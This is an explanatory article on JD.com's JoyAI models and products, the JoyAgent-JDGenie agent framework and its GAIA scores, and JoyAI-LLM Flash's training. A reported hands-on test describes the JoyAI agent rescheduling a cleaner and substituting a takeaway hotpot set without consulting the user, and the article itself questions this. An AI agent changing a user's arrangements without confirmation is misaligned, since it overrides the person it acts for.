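# JoyAI: JD.com's 2025 AI rebranding, its models and its agents

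## What JD put under the JoyAI name

JoyAI has been the Chinese online retailer JD.com's brand for its artificial intelligence models since July 2025. JD also runs its own warehouses, delivery network and online health service. Its earlier large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) were called ChatRhino in English and Yanxi in Chinese. JD already used its models heavily before the name changed. They handled 1.3 billion calls during its mid-year "618" sale in June 2025, according to Zhang (2025), in *JD's 618 Festival Smashes Records as AI Powers Next-Gen Retail Engine*.

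A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run it, whether or not the training data and code are public. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and passes each token (a word or a piece of one) through only a few of them. Its total number of parameters determines how much memory it needs, while the much smaller number used for each token, called active parameters, largely determines how much computation each token takes. An agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, calls tools such as a search engine or an ordering system, and acts on the results.

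### The two launches of 2025

JD presented JoyAI twice, so accounts of the rebranding differ on the date. In late July 2025, on the last day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, JD upgraded Yanxi to JoyAI and released its agent system JoyAgent as open source (Zhang, 2025, *JD.com Advances Embodied AI at WAIC 2025, Eyes Future of Intelligent Robots*). On 25 September, JD built the programme of its own technology conference, JDDiscovery, around the "newly upgraded large model brand JoyAI" (HKUST, 2025, *China Retail & E-commerce Weekly Update*).

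JD's own usage supports the July date. A white paper on AI toys by 京东 (JD's Chinese name) (2025), in circulation by early August, already described the company's toy and robot software as building on the JoyAI model. An article by JD's retail technology department, which survives on BestHub as *How JD’s Open‑Source Large‑Model Tools Are Shaping the Future of Enterprise AI*, says that JD upgraded the Yanxi brand to JoyAI, with models from 3 billion to 750 billion parameters.

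The July event looks more like a renaming of existing models than an upgrade. JD had already listed the same range of model sizes in June, and several products had the "Joy" prefix by then. New models under the JoyAI name came later.

### The lineup and the two efficiency figures

The June list is the most specific. Zhang names base models of 3, 10 and 81 billion parameters (the last called 81B Pro), a reasoning model called 81B-T1, a 470-billion-parameter model marked "Preview", and a mixture-of-experts model with 750 billion parameters, of which 40 billion (about 5%) are active on any given token. Zhang lists all six as proprietary, and JD offered none of them for download at either launch. The language model whose weights JD did release, JoyAI-LLM Flash, came out in 2026 with 48 billion parameters, a size not on the list.

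The rest of the range consists of speech models and digital humans, which are animated, talking figures generated by software. JD's merchants use digital humans mostly to sell goods in livestreams. JD said in September that version 4.0 of its digital-human platform cut livestreaming costs by 90%. An executive had already said in June that a digital host cost a tenth as much as a human one, so the saving may not be new to version 4.0.

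Two efficiency figures circulated with the JoyAI launch: inference (running a trained model) was 1.8 times faster, and training costs were 70% lower. According to TMTPost's *Alibaba and JD.com Double Down on AI*, He Xiaodong, a JD senior vice president, attributed the faster inference to an engine called Q-EPLB, which he said produces 3,000 tokens per second on each accelerator card. If so, the gain comes from how JD serves its models, and another operator running the same model would not automatically get it.

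EPLB usually stands for "expert parallelism load balancer". When a mixture of experts runs across many cards, each card holds some of the experts, and busy experts slow down the cards that hold them. A load balancer copies or moves the busy experts to even out the work. If Q-EPLB does this, its speed-up depends heavily on how uneven the load was before.

JD published no baseline with the figure, and the account of the launch omits the model, the card, the number of simultaneous requests and the previous speed. A "1.8x performance increase" could mean 1.8 times the old speed, which would put the old speed near 1,670 tokens per second, or a gain of 180%, which would put it near 1,070. Neither this figure nor the 70% figure is reliable enough for a cost estimate, and the 70% figure is the weaker of the two because it circulated with no method and no indication of which training runs JD was comparing.

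### The products of September 2025

JD's spending went into products more than into selling access to models, and He Xiaodong had given the reason in July. He warned against charging for model access by the token, compared it to the price war over smart speakers, and argued for earning money through products with a value of their own, as Zhang reported. (JD has since relaxed about tokens. In November 2026 it was running a marketplace for them, where its own cloud service sold alongside DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.)

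JD introduced two consumer products at JDDiscovery. Jingxi is a shopping and lifestyle app in which a model helps users choose products and place orders. TaTaTa, which TMTPost spells "HeTaTa", is an assistant in the form of a digital human, for tasks such as checking the weather and ordering food delivery. Its Chinese name combines the characters for "he", "she" and "it", all pronounced *ta*.

JoyInside lets manufacturers put JD's conversational models into toys, robots and wearable devices through a software kit, a plug-in module or a programming interface. In September 2025, JD claimed over 30 hardware brands and more than ten robot companies as partners. It also said that JoyInside had raised user engagement by more than 120%, again without giving a baseline. JD introduced JoyInside at the June sale, again at the Shanghai conference in July, and again in September as a flagship of the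 JoyAI brand.

JoyCode 2.0 is a coding platform for companies. It is an integrated development environment, a program for writing, running and correcting code. JD presented it alongside JoyAgent 3.0 as a tool for bringing AI into businesses. At the launch, JD gave less detail about JoyCode than about any of these other products.

### The name in 2026

Over the following year, JD extended the brand to new devices and new kinds of model. On 26 January 2026 it launched JoyGlance, a shopping agent that runs on JoyAI, on smart glasses made by the Chinese company Rokid, EqualOcean (2026) reported. In March it released the instruction-following version of JoyAI-LLM Flash, which it recommended for coding and building agents, according to GMT8 Press' *JD announced its AI progress* (2026).

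In July JD presented what it called a model matrix at that year's Shanghai conference. The new entries were JoyAI-Talker, a real-time voice model with memory and the ability to call tools, and JoyAI-Video-Edit, which lets a user edit a video while watching the preview. 钛媒体's *京东系统披露JoyAI模型矩阵，开源人类视角数据集* counts seven base models released since January, among them JoyAI-Echo, JoyAI-VL-Interaction and an image editor. The Chinese word for "released" (发布) can mean either announced or made available for download, so the count doesn't show how many of the models outsiders can run. At least two can be downloaded from JD Open Source, the company's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face: JoyAI-VL-Interaction and a version of the image editor for ComfyUI, a popular interface for image models.

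The theme of JDDiscovery on 9 September 2026 was "physical AI", meaning models that perceive and act in the material world through robots, vehicles and appliances. JD presented JoyAI-Echo WM, a world model that generates a scene with picture and sound and keeps changing it in response to the user's actions. It also released new versions of its specialised models for logistics, industrial design and medicine. According to JD's text for the day, published by 财经网 as *打造10万卡国产算力集群推出JoyAI世界模型，京东发布物理AI建设最新成果* (2026), JD and partners such as the chipmaker Moore Threads have built a cluster of 10,000 Chinese accelerator cards. The 100,000-card cluster in the headline is still a plan, as is the purchase of 3 million robots, 1 million driverless vehicles and 100,000 drones within five years.

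EgoLive, a dataset of people performing tasks in real settings, is past the planning stage. JD says it is open to outsiders and that institutions in more than eight countries have applied to use it. The word "applied" suggests that the data may not be available for immediate download.

JoyInside also grew, from 30-odd brands to more than 200 in a year. JD's post *When AI Adapts to People* (2026) describes a service in which users talk normally and connected devices work out what to do. JD's examples include a mattress that adjusts to the sleeper's physical state and a drinks machine that responds to the remark "I'm a little thirsty". By 11 November JoyInside had recorded more than 70 million interactions in over a million households, according to JD's *From Tokens to AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). That is roughly 70 per household since the service began, which is less use than the brand count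 suggests, although many of those households will have joined recently.

### The JoyAI app

JD also gave the name to a consumer app, whose purpose changed within months. The App Store listing for *JoyAI* describes a digital-human assistant whose main character, Dr. Joy, chats, recommends products, orders food and turns a user's photo into a talking figure. Its features overlap so much with TaTaTa's that it may well be the same product renamed, but that is a guess based on the feature lists.

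This digital-human app added shopping by video call on 7 September 2026. A user can point the camera at a pair of shoes and ask for the same ones, and the matching JD product appears inside the call. After the user confirms, the payment system accepts a voiceprint in place of a password, according to 中金在线's *首个能实时视频购物的AI数字人来了！JoyAI App实现“看见就能买，开口就下单”* (2026). A voiceprint identifies the speaker but doesn't show that they understood the price, so the confirmation step is the user's main protection. JD's advertising plays down that step. In its story about Singles' Day, the November sale, a mother points at a pack of diapers during a call, asks for more, and has an order "within seconds", with no mention of a confirmation.

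The current JoyAI app, a personal agent that runs errands, opened for invitation-only testing on 1 December 2026. Testers need a code and can use a website or an Android app; the iPhone version was still in review at launch. 中金在线's *京东JoyAI 开启公测，打造懂你需求、帮你办事的AI分身* (2026) carries JD's announcement, which describes four functions. The agent shops and books across JD's services and those of partners such as the ride-hailing company Didi and McDonald's. It telephones restaurants and other people on the user's behalf and reports back. It exchanges messages with the agents of the user's friends, and it remembers the user's habits and preferences. For purchases, JD says only that the agent finds the product, picks the variant, works out the discounts and buys once the user has confirmed.

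In a hands-on test described in 智东西's *有记忆还会打电话！京东掏出AI管家，靠它安排一日三餐靠谱吗？* (2026), a reporter asked the agent to arrange a hotpot evening for the next day by inviting two friends, booking a cleaner and buying the ingredients. The agent phoned one friend, learned that she could come and does not eat coriander, and questioned the other friend's agent. It then ordered food without coriander. The cleaner was meant to come before the guests, but no slot was free, so the agent moved the booking to the day after the party. It also ordered a takeaway hotpot set instead of ingredients. Given these changes, the article is too generous in concluding that the agent carried out every part of the instruction accurately. Both substitutions were sensible, but a user might have wanted a say in them.

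The same reporter uploaded a medical check-up report. The agent used it to plan a week of low-fat meals, remembered the findings, and later used them to choose takeaway dishes without being reminded. This purchase ended with an order card for the user to tap, which fits JD's statement about confirmation. The evidence here comes from two errands by one tester, and 陈 (2026), in *又一款能办事的AI来了！JoyAI开启邀请制公测*, notes that the success rate on complex tasks remains to be seen.

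JD has worked out rules for agents that pay by themselves, though it has not said that the app follows them. The Agent Autonomous Payment Protocol, or A2P2, dates from 11 June 2026 and ranks autonomy from L0, where a person confirms every payment, to L5, where the agent pays entirely alone. 杨 (2026), in *京东发布国内首个智能体自主支付协议*, describes how it works at the middle levels, L3 and L4:

1. The system turns a request, such as flowers for at most 200 yuan, into a "mandate" that a machine can check.
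2. Before any money moves, it compares the amount, the type of goods and the payee with the mandate. A 300-yuan bouquet leads to a refusal or a question to the user.
3. It verifies the user, the authorised version of the agent and the device on which the agent is running.
4. The money comes from a separate account with fixed limits on amount, purpose, time and payee, so the agent never touches the main account. The user can withdraw permission at any time.

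Based on JD's description of purchases, the JoyAI app would be at L0, the cautious end of this scale, so the spending limits are less urgent. Other permissions matter more for an agent that makes phone calls and holds medical findings, but JD does not address them in its announcement. It does not explain what the agent may tell a friend's agent, whether a cleaning appointment needs the same confirmation as a purchase, how a user deletes a memory, or whether the person who answers a call learns that the caller is a machine.

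### What JD announced, offered and released

In this table, "announced" means JD presented the item without naming a download or public service. "Service" means customers or partners can use it on JD's terms.

| Item | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, 3 to 750 billion parameters | June 2025; under the JoyAI name from July | Announced; JD uses its models internally |
| JoyInside | June 2025 | Service for hardware makers |
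| JoyAgent-JDGenie | July 2025 | Download (source code) |
| Jingxi app | September 2025 | Service |
| TaTaTa | September 2025 | Service |
| JoyCode 2.0 | September 2025 | Service for companies |
| Q-EPLB inference engine | September 2025 | Announced |
| JoyGlance | January 2026 | Service on Rokid glasses |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | 2026; Instruct version in March | Download (weights) |
| A2P2 payment protocol | June 2026 | Announced |
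| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 2026, by July | Download |
| JoyAI image editor | 2026, by July | Download |
| JoyAI-Echo | 2026, by July | Announced |
| JoyAI-Talker, JoyAI-Video-Edit | July 2026 | Announced |
| EgoLive dataset | 2026, by September | Open to outside users, apparently on application |
| Video shopping in the digital-human app | September 2026 | Service |
| JoyAI-Echo WM | September 2026 | Announced |
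| JoyAI-Med 3.0 | September 2026 | Service within JD Health |
| JoyAI app (personal agent) | 1 December 2026 | Service, by invitation |

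## How JoyAgent-JDGenie works and what its score shows

The agent system JoyAgent-JDGenie was the only thing JD presented under the JoyAI name in 2025 that came as a download. The *JoyAgent-JDGenie* entry in an online directory of AI projects dates the code's public release to 16 July 2025, ten days before JD announced it. The release contains the web page where a user types a request, the server behind it, the engine that runs the agents, and ready-made sub-agents for searching, writing code, handling files and producing reports or slides. In GMT8 Press' *JD Cloud officially open sources JoyAgent AI Agent* (2025), JD describes it as the first enterprise agent that is "100% open-source".

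The package does not include a language model, so anyone who installs it has to supply an access key for another provider's model and a second key for a web-search service. The project's README (its introductory document), *JoyAgent-JDGenie Open Source Documentation*, uses DeepSeek as its example. JD presents leaving out the model as independence, and it has some reason to. It compares JoyAgent with an Alibaba toolkit and the agent builder Coze, which both depend on a particular cloud platform. Because the model is supplied separately, people can also run and judge JoyAgent without using a JoyAI model.

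AIBars' *JoyAgent-JDGenie Project Details* lists the repository under Apache 2.0, which permits modification and commercial use. But SourcePulse's *joyagent-jdgenie* says the README doesn't specify a licence, so a company should check the licence file in the version it downloads.

In September 2025 JD added DataAgent, which answers questions about a company's own data by turning them into database queries. It also draws charts and looks for trends, anomalies and possible causes. In BestHub's *JoyAgent*, JD Cloud's developers say it produces a diagnostic report in about 20 minutes. They also report 75.35% accuracy on BirdSQL, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, which placed DataAgent seventh among 84 teams. DataAgent comes with rules for designing tables and fields, so a company with messy data has to reorganize it first.

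A further addition lets the agents search documents that mix text with images and tables. On the DoubleBench benchmark, JD counted 76.2% of the answers as correct, according to BestHub's *How JoyAgent Enables Multimodal RAG for Enterprise Knowledge Management*. The model GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 10, and answers that scored at least 7 counted as correct.

JD also announced JoyAgent 3.0 in September 2025. That version number seems to belong to the commercial product. Zhang reported that this product had reached 2.0 by June, when businesses were using it for customer service. The README's citation entry lists the open code as version 0.1.0, so a developer can learn little about the repository's code from the 3.0 announcement.

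### From a request to a finished report

JD's standard example, which also appears on JD Open Source, is a request to analyse recent trends between the US dollar and gold. JoyAgent answers it with a web page or a slide deck. Going by the parts JD describes, the work would run roughly like this:

1. The user types the request into the web page, and the server passes it to the language model with a list of the available sub-agents and tools.
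2. The model divides the request into tasks: find gold prices, find the dollar's exchange rate, look for news that explains both, compare them, and write up the result.
3. The engine works out which tasks depend on which. The two price searches don't need each other's results, so they run at the same time, while the comparison waits for both.
4. The search agent collects the pages. The code agent writes and runs a short program that lines up the two price series and draws a chart.
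5. The report agent writes the text and saves everything as a web page, slides or a plain text format called Markdown. The user sees the output arrive piece by piece.

A wrong price from step 4 would look as authoritative on the finished slide as a right one, so someone still has to check the figures.

Developers can connect more tools to the system. In JD's example, a developer adds a ticket tool for 12306, China's railway booking service, and asks for a seven-day trip for two from Beijing to Xinjiang. The system drafts an itinerary, looks up trains and writes a report. JD advertises installation with a single command, though users have run into failed builds and runtime errors, according to BestHub's *JD Open‑Sources JoyAgent‑JDGenie*.

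A new sub-agent needs only a name, a description, a list of parameters and a function to run. A program can do very little and still count as an agent here. For example, JD's sample "weather agent", which is only a template, returns "Today's weather is sunny" whatever the city.

JD's most quoted usage figure is its count of agents in internal operation, which rose from more than 14,000 in June 2025 to more than 20,000 in late July and more than 30,000 in September. JoyAgent's developers cite the July figure as proof of reliability, but it can't prove that because it doesn't measure how many tasks the agents get wrong. It also doesn't measure how often employees use the agents or how many are near copies of one another. If each template an employee adapts counts as a new agent, the total can double in three months with little change in the work done. The count also doesn't show how many of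 these agents run on the code that JD released.

### The design in the technical report

In October 2025, JoyAgent team members Liu, Xu, Liu and colleagues published a technical report, *JoyAgent-JDGenie*. Their system combines two established ways of organising an agent. A Plan-Execute agent writes a full plan, carries it out step by step and occasionally revises it. A ReAct agent (from "reasoning" and "acting") has no fixed plan and chooses each action based on the result of the previous one.

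Plan-Execute gives steadier results on tasks that break down neatly, while ReAct varies more from run to run but adapts better when the route to an answer is unclear. Liu and colleagues run both and compare the results, since each might cover the other's weakness. Each agent submits its answer with a record of its reasoning, tool calls and evidence, in a fixed format that keeps the exchange between agents focused.

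The report describes two ways of choosing a final answer. In the general design, three or five models vote. The system that JD tested had two candidates, a ReAct agent and a Plan-Execute team with separate roles for planning, searching and logic. Two candidates that disagree can't produce a majority, so a separate model, the critic, compares parts of their work and gives the final answer. The result therefore depends on how well the critic can recognise correct work.

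The memory has three layers. Working memory holds the current task's plan, tool results and messages between agents. Semantic memory keeps condensed lessons from finished tasks, including failures, and the system retrieves those most similar to the current task. Procedural memory holds the model's standing instructions, such as which sources to trust first or when to replan, and the system adjusts them as it gains experience.

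Liu and colleagues credit this arrangement with "unbounded historical continuity", but they did not test the layers separately. Their benchmark would also be a poor test of long-term memory, because its questions are unrelated to one another. Developers who want JoyAgent for its memory therefore have no measurements of how well it works.

The tools are easier to judge:

- Search covers Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, along with Wikipedia, research papers and GitHub. The agent rewrites an ambiguous query in several forms before searching, and it can only search, visit and read pages.
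- Code runs in an isolated Python environment. The system keeps a log of each run, so that another agent can find an error.
- Seventeen file readers handle PDFs, spreadsheets, presentations, images, audio and video, and return their contents in a fixed structure.

According to the report, these tools improved Plan-Execute baselines by 30–60%, though its tables include no run without them. The README also lists "tool evolution" among JoyAgent's innovations, meaning that the system breaks existing tools into parts and recombines them into new ones. But the technical report, published months after the first release, describes agents that generate and refine their own tools as a direction for future research. The report is probably the more reliable source on what the tested system did.

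### What made a difference on GAIA

JD tested the system on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants with 466 questions at three levels of difficulty. One sample question, reproduced in Steel.dev's *GAIA*, asks for the actual enrolment of a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. Each answer is a number, a few words or a short list, and the scoring gives no partial credit. GAIA is therefore a fair test of finding facts, but weak evidence about the quality of a long report on gold.

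GAIA's maintainers publish the answers to 165 validation questions but keep the test set answers private. They ask developers not to train on the public questions. This request is relevant to JoyAI-LLM Flash because JD used GAIA questions to train it.

JD's headline score is 75.2% on the validation questions in a single run (Pass@1). The system ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, not on a JoyAI model, and the comparison of base models doesn't include JD's own models either. The score is therefore a result for JD's agent software and doesn't measure the models JD trains.

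The comparisons behind the headline score are more useful to someone building an agent than the score itself. The table converts JD's percentages into the number of questions answered correctly, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Choice | Score | Correct out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | | |
| Single ReAct agent | 71.5% | 118 |
| Planning and search roles | 69.9% | 115 |
| Planning, search and logic roles | 70.3% | 116 |
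| All roles plus a browser agent, version A | 52.7% | 87 |
| All roles plus a browser agent, version B | 58.8% | 97 |
| Fusion: single agent, three roles and a critic | 75.2% | 124 |
| **Base model** | | |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.2% | 124 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.3% | 113 |
| o4-mini | 66.1% | 109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.8% | 92 |
| **Search engine** | | |
| Google | 75.2% | 124 |
| DuckDuckGo | 70.9% | 117 |
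| All three engines combined | 68.5% | 113 |
| Bing | 58.8% | 97 |

The base model and the search engine affect the score most. Replacing Claude 4 Sonnet with GPT-4.1 lowers the number of correct answers by 32, and replacing Google with Bing lowers it by 27. Liu and colleagues note that the model comparison reflects coding skill more than skill at ordinary tool calling, because JoyAgent's agents act by writing Python code. A model that codes poorly but handles ordinary tool calls well might do better in a different agent.

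Combining the search engines gave a worse result than using Google alone, although the authors recommend combining them to avoid relying on one provider. They suggest that Google did better because of its finer filters for date, place and category, which they accessed through a paid service. Extra results from the other engines may also have displaced better ones. A builder could keep a second engine as a backup in case the first fails, instead of always merging their results.

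Adding a browser agent, which can operate web pages rather than just read them, to the three roles reduced the number of correct answers by 19 to 29. Operating a page offers many more chances to go wrong than reading it, and browser work is easy for people but hard for machines, according to the report. This finding is the most likely to be out of date, since models have become much better at using browsers.

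Splitting the work among specialised roles brought no clear benefit. The simple ReAct agent did slightly better overall, which surprised the authors. They write that several roles "significantly improve" results on the hardest questions, but the difference is too small to support this. Of the 26 such questions in the validation set, the three-role team answered nine correctly and the single agent answered eight.

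Fusion added six correct answers to the single agent's total, three of them at the hardest level. But it requires running both systems and then the critic, which probably more than doubles the cost. JD's tables compare accuracy but not cost, so they don't show whether spending the same money another way would have improved the score more.

### How far the score can be trusted

With 165 questions, chance alone moves a score by several points. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For a score of 75.2%, it is about 3.4 points, or between five and six questions. If two systems are tested on separate sets of 165 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.8 points.

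JoyAgent's nearest rival in the report is MiroFlow, another open-source system, which scored 74.5%. MiroFlow answered 123 questions correctly and JoyAgent 124, which is effectively a tie. Both scored 82.4% on Pass@3, meaning each answered 136 questions correctly in at least one of three runs. By contrast, the losses from Bing, GPT-4.1 and the browser agent are too large to attribute to chance.

The six-question gain from fusion falls in between. Both systems answered the same questions, so they should be compared only on those where one was right and the other wrong. If fusion gained six questions and lost none, chance would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. If it gained nine and lost three, chance would do so about 15% of the time. JD would have to publish the results for each question to show which case is closer to the truth, because the totals are consistent with both.

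JD also chose its best configuration using the same 165 questions on which it reports the score. When a developer picks the best of many versions this way, part of the winning score is luck. The test set is a better guide because its answers are private, and JoyAgent does worse there. The README gives 65.12% and the later technical report gives 67.1%, a difference of about six of roughly 300 questions. Either figure summarizes the system more fairly than 75.2%, although the test questions may also be somewhat harder.

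JD's own README contradicts the report's claim to the best result among open-source systems. It lists four agents with higher validation scores: Alita (87.27%), Skywork (82.42%), AWorld (77.58%) and Langfun (76.97%). The technical report's results table omits the first three and gives Langfun 71.52%. AWorld, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, is clearly open source, and Liu and colleagues cite its public code.

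The choice of model explains some of the remaining lead. JD's headline score used Claude 4, while MiroFlow ran mainly on the older Claude 3.7. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, JoyAgent scored 68.3%, about ten questions behind MiroFlow and roughly level with OWL, an open-source system that scored 69.1% with the same model. The comparison is imperfect because these rivals used other models alongside Claude, but it suggests that JD's lead came more from Anthropic's newer model than from JoyAgent's architecture.

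JoyAgent's design seems to add something over a plain agent. Researchers at Princeton University ran their own general-purpose agent on the same 165 questions and published the results as *GAIA Benchmark*. Their best score with o4-mini was 58.18%, against JoyAgent's 66.1%, and their best with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 64.24%, against JoyAgent's 68.3%. JoyAgent was tuned on these questions, so its true margin is probably smaller. In the Princeton runs, the same Claude 3.7 configuration scored only 35.76% in a different agent, which shows how much the software around a model can matter.

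Princeton also reports what those runs cost. Its top score, 64.85%, came from a $666 run with Claude Opus 4, while a $122 run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got one fewer question right. A business comparing agents would want to know JoyAgent's cost too.

### GAIA and JoyAgent in 2026

JoyAgent has since fallen far behind on GAIA, where a test-set entry from 3 June 2026 scored 93.36%, about 26 points above JoyAgent's best. GAIA's maintainers closed the validation leaderboard because it was "no longer informative". The official board lists only each system's best run, so these scores overstate the performance a user would typically get.

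Most of the leading systems on GAIA also use other companies' models, so JD's use of Claude was normal. The Alibaba Cloud system that shared first place in April 2026 combined Alibaba's Qwen with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, according to Steel.dev. JoyAgent would almost certainly score higher with a current model, so its 2025 score is a poor guide to how it would perform today.

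It is less clear whether JD still maintains the project. Around March 2026, SourcePulse reported that the code had last changed four weeks earlier, that nobody had proposed changes in the previous 30 days, and that the project's responsiveness was "Inactive". In July, JD still featured JoyAgent at the top of its GitHub page, and 11,900 users had bookmarked it there. In *From AI Models to the Physical World* (2026), JD did not mention it among the highlights of its September conference. A company that adopts the code should expect to fix and update its own copy.

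JD has another open-source agent framework, OxyGent, written in Python and designed to make multi-agent systems modular and easier to observe. JD Open Source lists a paper on OxyGent at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology.

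## How JoyAI-LLM Flash was built and what it takes to run

JoyAgent's benchmark scores came from other companies' models, so the best evidence of JD's own work on language models is JoyAI-LLM Flash. Anyone can download it, and JD has documented it in full. Its weights were on Hugging Face by 15 February 2026, when kernelpool contributed code for running the model on Apple computers (*Add JoyAI LLM Flash*, 2026). JD's publicity came later. A headline of 24 March, listed among the related stories to 每日经济新闻's *京东开源实时视频视觉语言交互模型JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026), announced that JD had open-sourced the model. The technical report, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) by Xue, He and colleagues, followed in April.

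### The design

The model is a mixture of experts with 48.9 billion parameters in 40 layers. The first layer sends every token through the same network. Each of the other 39 layers has 256 experts, and a small router picks eight of them for each token. Each of these layers also has a shared expert that processes every token and captures what is common to all text. The model can take in 128K tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel.

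The design draws on two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. It uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's record of earlier tokens so that long inputs take less memory. The design is similar enough to DeepSeek-V3's that kernelpool could base the Apple version on existing code for that model.

The technical report gives three counts of active parameters: 2.7 billion, 3.2 billion "including embeddings", and 3.28 billion. Embeddings are the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. With a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per token, one table holds about 264 million parameters. Separate tables for input and output would together hold about 0.53 billion, and subtracting that from 3.28 billion leaves 2.75 billion. The three figures are therefore probably the same count, with and without embeddings, truncated at different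 decimal places. JD uses the lowest figure when it calls the model sparser than its rivals. That comparison is fair only if the rivals' counts also leave out embeddings.

### Pretraining on 20.7 trillion tokens

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. JD's text came from English and Chinese web pages collected up to October 2025, public code, tens of millions of PDF documents, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote or rewrote. Training went through four stages:

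1. The foundational stage used a broad mix of text to build general language ability.
2. The second stage raised the share of code and mathematics, while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) began to fall.
3. Mid-training concentrated on the highest-quality data. More than 60% of the tokens in this stage were synthetic, to strengthen reasoning.
4. The last stage lengthened the context from 4,096 tokens to 64K and then to 128K.

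Xue and colleagues don't say how the 20.7 trillion tokens were divided among the stages. They credit the Muon optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, with keeping training stable. Their runs with the more common Adam optimiser had repeated jumps in error that they had to correct manually, though the report includes no curves comparing the two optimisers.

From mid-training on, JD also trained a small extra layer to predict several tokens ahead, a technique called multi-token prediction. When the finished model runs, this layer proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one at a time.

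Developers normally delete training text that overlaps with benchmark questions. JD found that its filter deleted too much, so it added a list of phrases to let through, aiming to remove only true overlaps. The report gives no measurement of how many benchmark questions remained, and any that did could affect the model's test scores.

### Other companies' models as tools

JD relied on rival models at almost every step of preparing the data.

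| Model | Developer | What JD used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, several sizes | Alibaba | Filtering web pages, grading code, removing poor prompts, writing some answers |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Writing solutions to science problems and examples of coding, searching and using a terminal |
| DeepSeek-OCR | DeepSeek | Reading PDFs |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu | Playing the agent in simulated conversations with users |
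| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | Writing some answers |

To grade code, JD had a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters score each sample ten times and kept the lowest score. JD then trained a much smaller Qwen model to imitate those scores, because running the large one over the whole collection would have cost too much.

Training on the output of stronger open models is common and quick, but it passes on their mistakes and quirks. JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained this way, so it is not an independent alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek. Part of its ability to use tools was copied from DeepSeek's larger model.

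The technical report also lists JoyAI-LLM Pro among the "open-source models" that wrote answers for training, but JD does not appear to offer it for download. The report gives no size, reference or link for it, and the seven official versions that Mingke977 lists in *JoyAI-LLM-Flash Official Collection Notice* are all Flash. JoyAI-LLM Pro may be the "81B Pro" from JD's June 2025 lineup, but only the name suggests this. Until JD releases it, outsiders can't check what it contributed.

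### From base model to assistant

After pretraining, JD turned the base model into an assistant in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers. JD mixed examples containing long reasoning with examples containing direct answers, and found that the long examples also improved the model's direct answers. Code and agent tasks made up about 30% of the training data.

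The software examples took the most engineering. JD collected bug fixes, new features and other changes from GitHub projects in 12 programming languages. Agents built a working copy of each project, with people helping when a build failed, and ran the project's tests before and after the original change. JD then used those tests to check a model's own attempts at the change, and trained on the attempts that passed.

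To train JoyAI-LLM Flash to search, JD had DeepSeek-V3.2 use a search tool to answer 6,601 questions from seven benchmarks, including GAIA. Where a source supplied correct answers, JD kept only the runs that reached them. The GAIA questions probably came from its public validation set, although the report gives no breakdown, so a high score on that set could reflect memorization. The same caution applies to SimpleQA and FRAMES, which are also among the seven. JD reports no GAIA score for the model, and GAIA's test set would be a more reliable way to get one.

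The second step was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same question to train the model to favour the better one. JD ran 1,000 steps with a batch size of 256, so it used at most 256,000 pairs. The worse answers were failed attempts from the previous step, chosen for common faults such as inventing facts and ignoring instructions.

Reinforcement learning was the last stage of training. The model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes successful answers more likely. JD first had the model try each question ten times and dropped the ones it always solved. Training began with questions it solved about 80% of the time and moved gradually to questions it solved about 20% of the time.

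### How FiberPO works

A reinforcement learning update can ruin a model by changing it too much, so most methods limit each update. GRPO, a method from DeepSeek, limits the change for each token separately, while GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, limits it for the answer as a whole. JD's method, FiberPO, does both. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Fibration Policy Optimization* using the geometry of fibre bundles, but the method needs only averages and cut-offs.

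Take an answer of *T* tokens. For each token, the ratio *r* is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The log-ratio *x* = ln *r* is positive if the token has become more likely. The advantage *A* measures how much better the answer did than expected. FiberPO maximises the average of *G* × *A*, first over the tokens of each answer and then over all answers, where *G* is a limited version of *r*. For a token that has become more likely,

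ln *G* = [*g*(*m*⁺) − *g*(*m*⁻)] + [clip(*x* − *m*⁺) + clip(*m*⁻)]

Here *m*⁺ is the sum of the positive log-ratios in the answer divided by *T*, and *m*⁻ is the same for the negative ones, with the minus sign dropped. The function "clip" cuts a number off at a small limit ε in either direction. For a token that has become less likely, the second bracket is clip(*x* + *m*⁻) − clip(*m*⁺). The first bracket is the same for every token and controls how far the answer as a whole has moved. The second controls how far one token has moved relative to the rest. If no number exceeds a limit, the terms cancel and *G* equals *r*.

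The function *g* is the trajectory gate ("trajectory" is the technical term for a whole answer). Each direction has a budget *C*, and the gate has three settings:

- If *m* is within the budget, *g*(*m*) = *m*, so the gate changes nothing.
- If *m* is slightly over, between *C* and *C* + *C*/*T*, then *g*(*m*) = (*T* + 1)*C* − *T* × *m*, which falls steeply as *m* rises.
- If *m* is further over, *g*(*m*) = 0.

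FiberPO averages rises and falls separately because they can cancel each other out. If two tokens have log-ratios of 0.30 and two have −0.30, the overall average is zero, even though the answer has changed a great deal. The separate averages, each taken over all four tokens, are 0.15 in each direction.

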